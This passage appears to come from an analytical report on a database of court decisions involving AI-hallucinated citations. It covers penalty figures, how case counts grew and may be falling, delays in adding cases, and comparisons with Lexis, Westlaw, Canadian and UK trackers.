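The penalty column combines fines with legal costs. Charlotin lists 28,000 dollars for Lewis v. Eagle County Government, a Colorado case in which the court imposed a 3,000 dollar fine and added 25,000 dollars in costs in a later order. Costs compensate the other side, so they depend heavily on how much its lawyers charged and how long they spent on the problem.

The largest amount in an entry for an American lawyer is $110,204.38, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) divides this into a $15,500 penalty and $94,704.38 in fees. The court set the penalty at $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. The $31,100 in Lacey v. State Farm included no fine. Two law firms had to pay $26,100 towards the fees of the special master, a private adjudicator the court had appointed, and $5,000 to the defendant.

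A large monetary figure can also have little to do with AI. Craig Wright, who had falsely claimed to be the inventor of Bitcoin, had to pay £100,000 in costs after an English judge restricted his ability to bring new claims. His misconduct included false AI citations, but the judge was mainly concerned with his years of meritless litigation, lies and forgery.

Charlotin lists a penalty of 1 dollar for Kheir v. Titan Team, the Texas bankruptcy case, but gives the outcome as a costs order, six hours of training on generative AI and a bar referral. The 1 looks like a placeholder for costs of an unknown amount. He also lists a "1", without a currency, in one of the two Brazilian entries, where the court had doubled the court costs. Vaquill excluded such figures when it calculated a median of 3,000 dollars for American lawyer entries, but that median still combines fines and fees.

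A case may involve a monetary penalty even if its penalty column is blank. In Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton, a California lawyer had to pay $2,500, but Charlotin lists the payment under the outcome instead, so a program that reads only the penalty column will miss it. Amounts from other countries are in local currency and need converting before comparison.

### Details and reports

Older entries tend to have more explanation and fewer standard codes. Many from 2024 and early 2025 have long summaries like the one for Mata. Others have only a label such as "Fake citations", with no category or number. A researcher who counts only the standard codes could miss these entries, even though "Fake citations" plainly belongs in the "Fabricated" category.

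Many newer entries contain little besides codes. Of the 50 entries from January 2026, only 7 have any note beyond the coded fields and a credit, and two of those notes are just links. This is probably because cases now arrive so quickly. As a result, most recent codes lack the explanation readers would need to check them.

Charlotin uses Gemini for translations and some summaries, so the summaries need checking too. He labels the summary of Nitzan v. Adar BaEmakim Properties, an Israeli case about false Supreme Court quotations, "Summary by Gemini 2.5". Quoting it as if it were the judgment would be a mistake.

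The last column links to PelAIkan's reports on some of the filings, which are not part of the decisions.

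## What the counts show and what they leave out

### Who gets caught

For her Stanford CIS study *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases to find out which lawyers get caught. She started with the CSV file of 9 October 2025 and kept the 117 American entries with a lawyer, federal defender or paralegal in the party column. After checking the court orders, she removed two entries about people who had no lawyer and one duplicate. That is a low error rate, but her check could not find lawyers' cases that Charlotin had misclassified as pro se.

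The 114 cases involved 129 firms and public offices, because some briefs had lawyers from more than one firm. Lawyers working alone accounted for 65 of the 129 and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers for 51, together 90 percent. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The false material came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases (56 percent) and from the defendant's in 35. The other 15 were mostly matters such as bankruptcies, where neither label fits well.

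Pfefferkorn concluded that the typical offender is a solo lawyer or small firm representing a plaintiff and using ChatGPT, but she counted these three traits separately and did not report how many cases had all three. The evidence for ChatGPT is the weakest, since a tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT. Repeat offenders also affect the counts in a sample this small. Five lawyers account for 12 of the 114 cases, and one of them had four in 30 days.

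Her figures describe lawyers whose mistakes ended up in a court order. They do not give the risk for a lawyer at a small firm, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs small firms file. If solo lawyers and small firms write 90 percent of such briefs, they get caught about as often per brief as larger firms do, but if they write half, they get caught nine times as often. A researcher would need the number of briefs filed by firms of each size and the share written with AI to calculate the actual rates. Even then, small firms might get caught more often only because opponents check their briefs more suspiciously.

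The figure for plaintiffs seems more reliable, because most lawsuits have both a plaintiff and a defendant. But the two sides may hire different kinds of firm, and a defendant with a large legal budget can afford to check every citation in the plaintiff's brief.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the software company Clio, compared more than 955 documented American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023, and calculated a rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. This is a reasonable estimate of how often an American lawsuit leads to a database entry, but a poor estimate of the risk of using AI, since most of those 40 million cases presumably had no AI-written brief. Clio also warned that the count includes only the hallucinations somebody caught.

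### Growth, and a possible fall

The number of entries has grown rapidly. Vaquill sorted the American entries involving lawyers by year and found 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 10 October. The worldwide total rose from 87 in May 2025 to 712 that December, and Robert reported 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) described 2025 as "an explosion of hallucination incidents", but the counts measure only recorded cases.

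The Fifth Circuit used the database as evidence of a worsening problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote on 18 February that Charlotin had identified 239 cases of hallucination by lawyers in the United States. The count excludes pro se litigants and judges, according to a footnote in the opinion. Pro se litigants account for most American entries, so quoting the figure without the footnote risks making the American total look far too small.

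Elrod called it a problem "that is getting worse—not better". One total cannot show a trend, but she also listed 11 decisions from lower courts in her circuit. One was from 2024, eight were from 2025 and two were from the first week of February 2026. These were only examples, but they fit Charlotin's yearly counts at the time.

The trend may have turned soon afterwards. Robert gives worldwide counts for each quarter of 2026, and dividing them by the number of days gives the pace:

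| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

The database already has many more cases involving American lawyers for 2026 than for 2025, but the worldwide pace of cases has fallen since the start of the year. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Part of the fall may not be real, because he keeps adding old cases.

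### Late additions

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of how AI models choose legal authorities, reported that the database had 2,203 entries in October 2026, with 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The database had 712 entries when Bloomberg Government reported on it on 29 December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 227 older decisions during 2026. This increased the count for the years up to 2025 by almost a third after those years were over.

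The quarterly counts have the same problem. They add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 total for earlier years, almost exactly Demir's figure. The quarters must therefore refer to when courts decided the cases, not to when Charlotin added them. When Robert's article appeared, late additions to the first quarter had been accumulating for almost eight months, and those to the third quarter for less than two.

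The third quarter would need only 23 percent more cases to match the first quarter's current count. Given what happened to the earlier years' counts, much of the fall between the two quarters could disappear. The fourth quarter's drop is harder to dismiss, because at the first quarter's pace it would have had about 277 cases by 23 November, more than twice as many as Charlotin had recorded. Some of the missing cases are probably late, since the most recent weeks are always the least complete, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

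Anyone with old copies of the CSV file could measure this delay directly by comparing them. A single download is not enough because Vaquill's list of the file's fields includes the date of the decision but not the date the case was added.

### Other reasons the numbers change

More lawyers using AI would produce more hallucinations even if the models stayed the same. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent the year before. These students are a small part of the profession, and the survey does not cover pro se litigants, but AI use is unlikely to be falling elsewhere.

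The models' error rates matter too, and they have not fallen steadily. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match. The rate was around 25 percent for the early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, and then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1.

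Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check. A model with a lower error rate can still produce more false citations if it cites enough cases.

This experiment gives good reason to doubt that each new model automatically reduces the problem. It does not refute Charlotin's explanation for the 2026 decline, because Liu and colleagues tested none of that year's models. Their chart of the growing number of court filings is not separate evidence, because they merged their own list with his.

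Better models would also take time to affect the counts. In Fletcher, the lawyer filed her brief about three months before the court asked her to explain it on 18 December 2025, and the court fined her 2,500 dollars two months later. If other cases take as long, many cases decided in late 2026 will involve briefs written that spring or summer.

More citation checking can raise or lower the count. Judges and opponents who check more citations find more fakes, but when the people writing the briefs check more, fewer fakes reach a court. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library. If the rule works, Florida should have fewer new entries, but it may also make judges there more alert to fake citations, which could add entries.

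Charlotin has also become better at finding cases. He told Robert that he uses referrals, targeted searches, and automated extraction and tagging, and the standard notices on Westlaw and Lexis make it easier for others to send him cases. The way cases are found affects small local counts most. Cronkite News (2025) reported that Arizona had six federal cases in the database, second among American jurisdictions to the Southern District of Florida, which had seven. One active contributor following Florida or Arizona could easily have changed that ranking.

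The table cannot distinguish between these explanations because it records only the resulting cases. Independent counts help test at least one of them, that Charlotin simply got better at searching.

### The Lexis and Westlaw counts

In early June 2026 the librarian at UNC Law Library compared the database with Lexis and Westlaw, counting the decisions that carried each service's notice about fake citations.

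| | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Lexis had 93 percent as many federal cases as Charlotin's database, and Westlaw had 90 percent. The gap is wider for state courts, where Lexis had 64 percent as many and Westlaw 45 percent, even though their state figures also include the American territories.

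The likely reason is that the services include few state trial court rulings. The Volokh Conspiracy reported that of the 11 opinions Eugene Volokh found on Westlaw in March 2025, eight came from federal trial courts, two from state appeals courts and only one from a state trial court. Charlotin can add a state trial ruling that someone emails him, even if Westlaw doesn't have it.

Other differences probably matter less. An entry in the database can cover several rulings in one case, while the services mark each document separately. Lexis was replacing its notice that week, and its count of 889 includes only decisions with the old wording.

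Estimating how many cases all the lists miss requires knowing how far the lists overlap, so Charlotin's total, though the highest, does not by itself show that his database is nearly complete. Suppose that 700 of the 889 Lexis decisions are also in the database. Together, the two lists would then have 1,058 + 889 − 700 = 1,247 different decisions, and the database would contain 79 percent of the Lexis decisions. If it contained the same share of all decisions, there would be about 1,340 in total, and nearly 100 would be missing from both lists. If all 889 were in the database, the same calculation would give a total of 1,058, with none missing.

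UNC Law Library does not report how many cases the lists share, so a researcher would first have to match them case by case. Even then, the estimate would probably be too low. The method assumes that the lists find cases independently, but some of Charlotin's contributors find cases through Lexis and Westlaw alerts, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance. The method also cannot account for decisions that had almost no chance of getting onto any list, such as a ruling that a county court never put online.

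### Canada and the United Kingdom

Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who is building a citation checker called CaseCheck, used keyword searches to find publicly available Canadian decisions from 1 January 2024 to 10 March 2026 that flagged nonexistent cases. He found 111 decisions with at least 211 fictitious cases between them (Macintosh Zheng, 2026, *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*).

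In 82 of the 111 decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had invented the cases. In the other 29, it did not conclusively establish their source. Counting only the decisions linked to AI would give a total about a quarter lower than Macintosh Zheng's. Charlotin might accept some of the 29, since he includes cases where he thinks the court implied AI use. He also includes false quotations and other errors, such as the Quebec landlord's mistranslated civil code, which a count of nonexistent cases leaves out. A Canadian total from his database could therefore be higher or lower than 111.

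Macintosh Zheng used the same kind of search for each period and found 7 decisions for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 24 for the first ten weeks of 2026. This growth therefore can't be due to Charlotin's contributors becoming better at finding cases. These counts are some of the best evidence that the growth in 2025 was real, but they end in March 2026, too early to show whether the later fall was real.

The British barrister Matthew Lee uses a looser rule. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, along with related false citations, and he warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. He counts research entries, which are not always separate judgments. The count reached 100 on 28 October 2026, up from 76 eight weeks earlier (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026).

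That rise is consistent with Charlotin's falling counts, because it reflects when Lee added cases, not when courts decided them. But Lee, unlike Charlotin, does not think better technology has mostly dealt with the problem. He wrote that in early 2025 he had expected it to do so by now, but "was proved wrong".

A third count covers much of the same ground but gives a very different number. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 where people had not disclosed their use of AI or an AI tool had caused some other problem. The Bureau's figure leaves out Scotland, Northern Ireland and earlier years, all of which Lee covers. It also includes a case that may have involved no hallucination. A police officer had given Microsoft's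 Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement that way.

A fair comparison with Charlotin's database would need his Canadian entries as they stood in March 2026 and his British ones as they stood that October. The country filter shows the current entries, which include cases he added later. Comparing countries within the database is also risky. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to get there, which partly explains the large American share.

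### From a false citation to an entry

A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it and raises it with the court, the court addresses it in writing, the decision becomes public, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds it.

Fletcher could have dropped out of the count at several points. The judges themselves listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the lawyer's brief and asked her to explain them. They had already decided the appeal on 6 January 2026 and could have stopped there, but they wrote a second opinion about the brief, and a federal appeals court's opinions are easy to find. A county judge who spots a fake case might just ignore it and rule on the rest of the argument.

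Volokh makes a similar argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026). He thinks that, in addition to the missing state trial rulings, many hallucinations probably go unnoticed and courts probably don't mention many of those that people notice. He doesn't estimate how many there are of each, and such estimates would be hard to make.

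If, hypothetically, half the false citations reaching each of the five steps passed it, about 1 in 32 would enter the database. If the share at each step rose to 60 percent, about 1 in 13 would, and the list would grow two and a half times as fast even if people filed no more false citations than before. The shares probably also differ between groups. A pro se litigant suing a bank faces lawyers who are paid to check citations, while two neighbours suing each other without lawyers may never look up the cases the other cites.

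Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would capture sanctions in courts whose decisions rarely go online, but not warnings or fakes that nobody noticed.

The most direct way to measure those would be to check every citation in a random sample of briefs, whether or not anyone had complained. Researchers would also need to check briefs from before ChatGPT, because lawyers made mistakes then too. Using their own checker, Liu and colleagues found several citation errors in briefs lawyers had filed in state supreme courts before language models were available.
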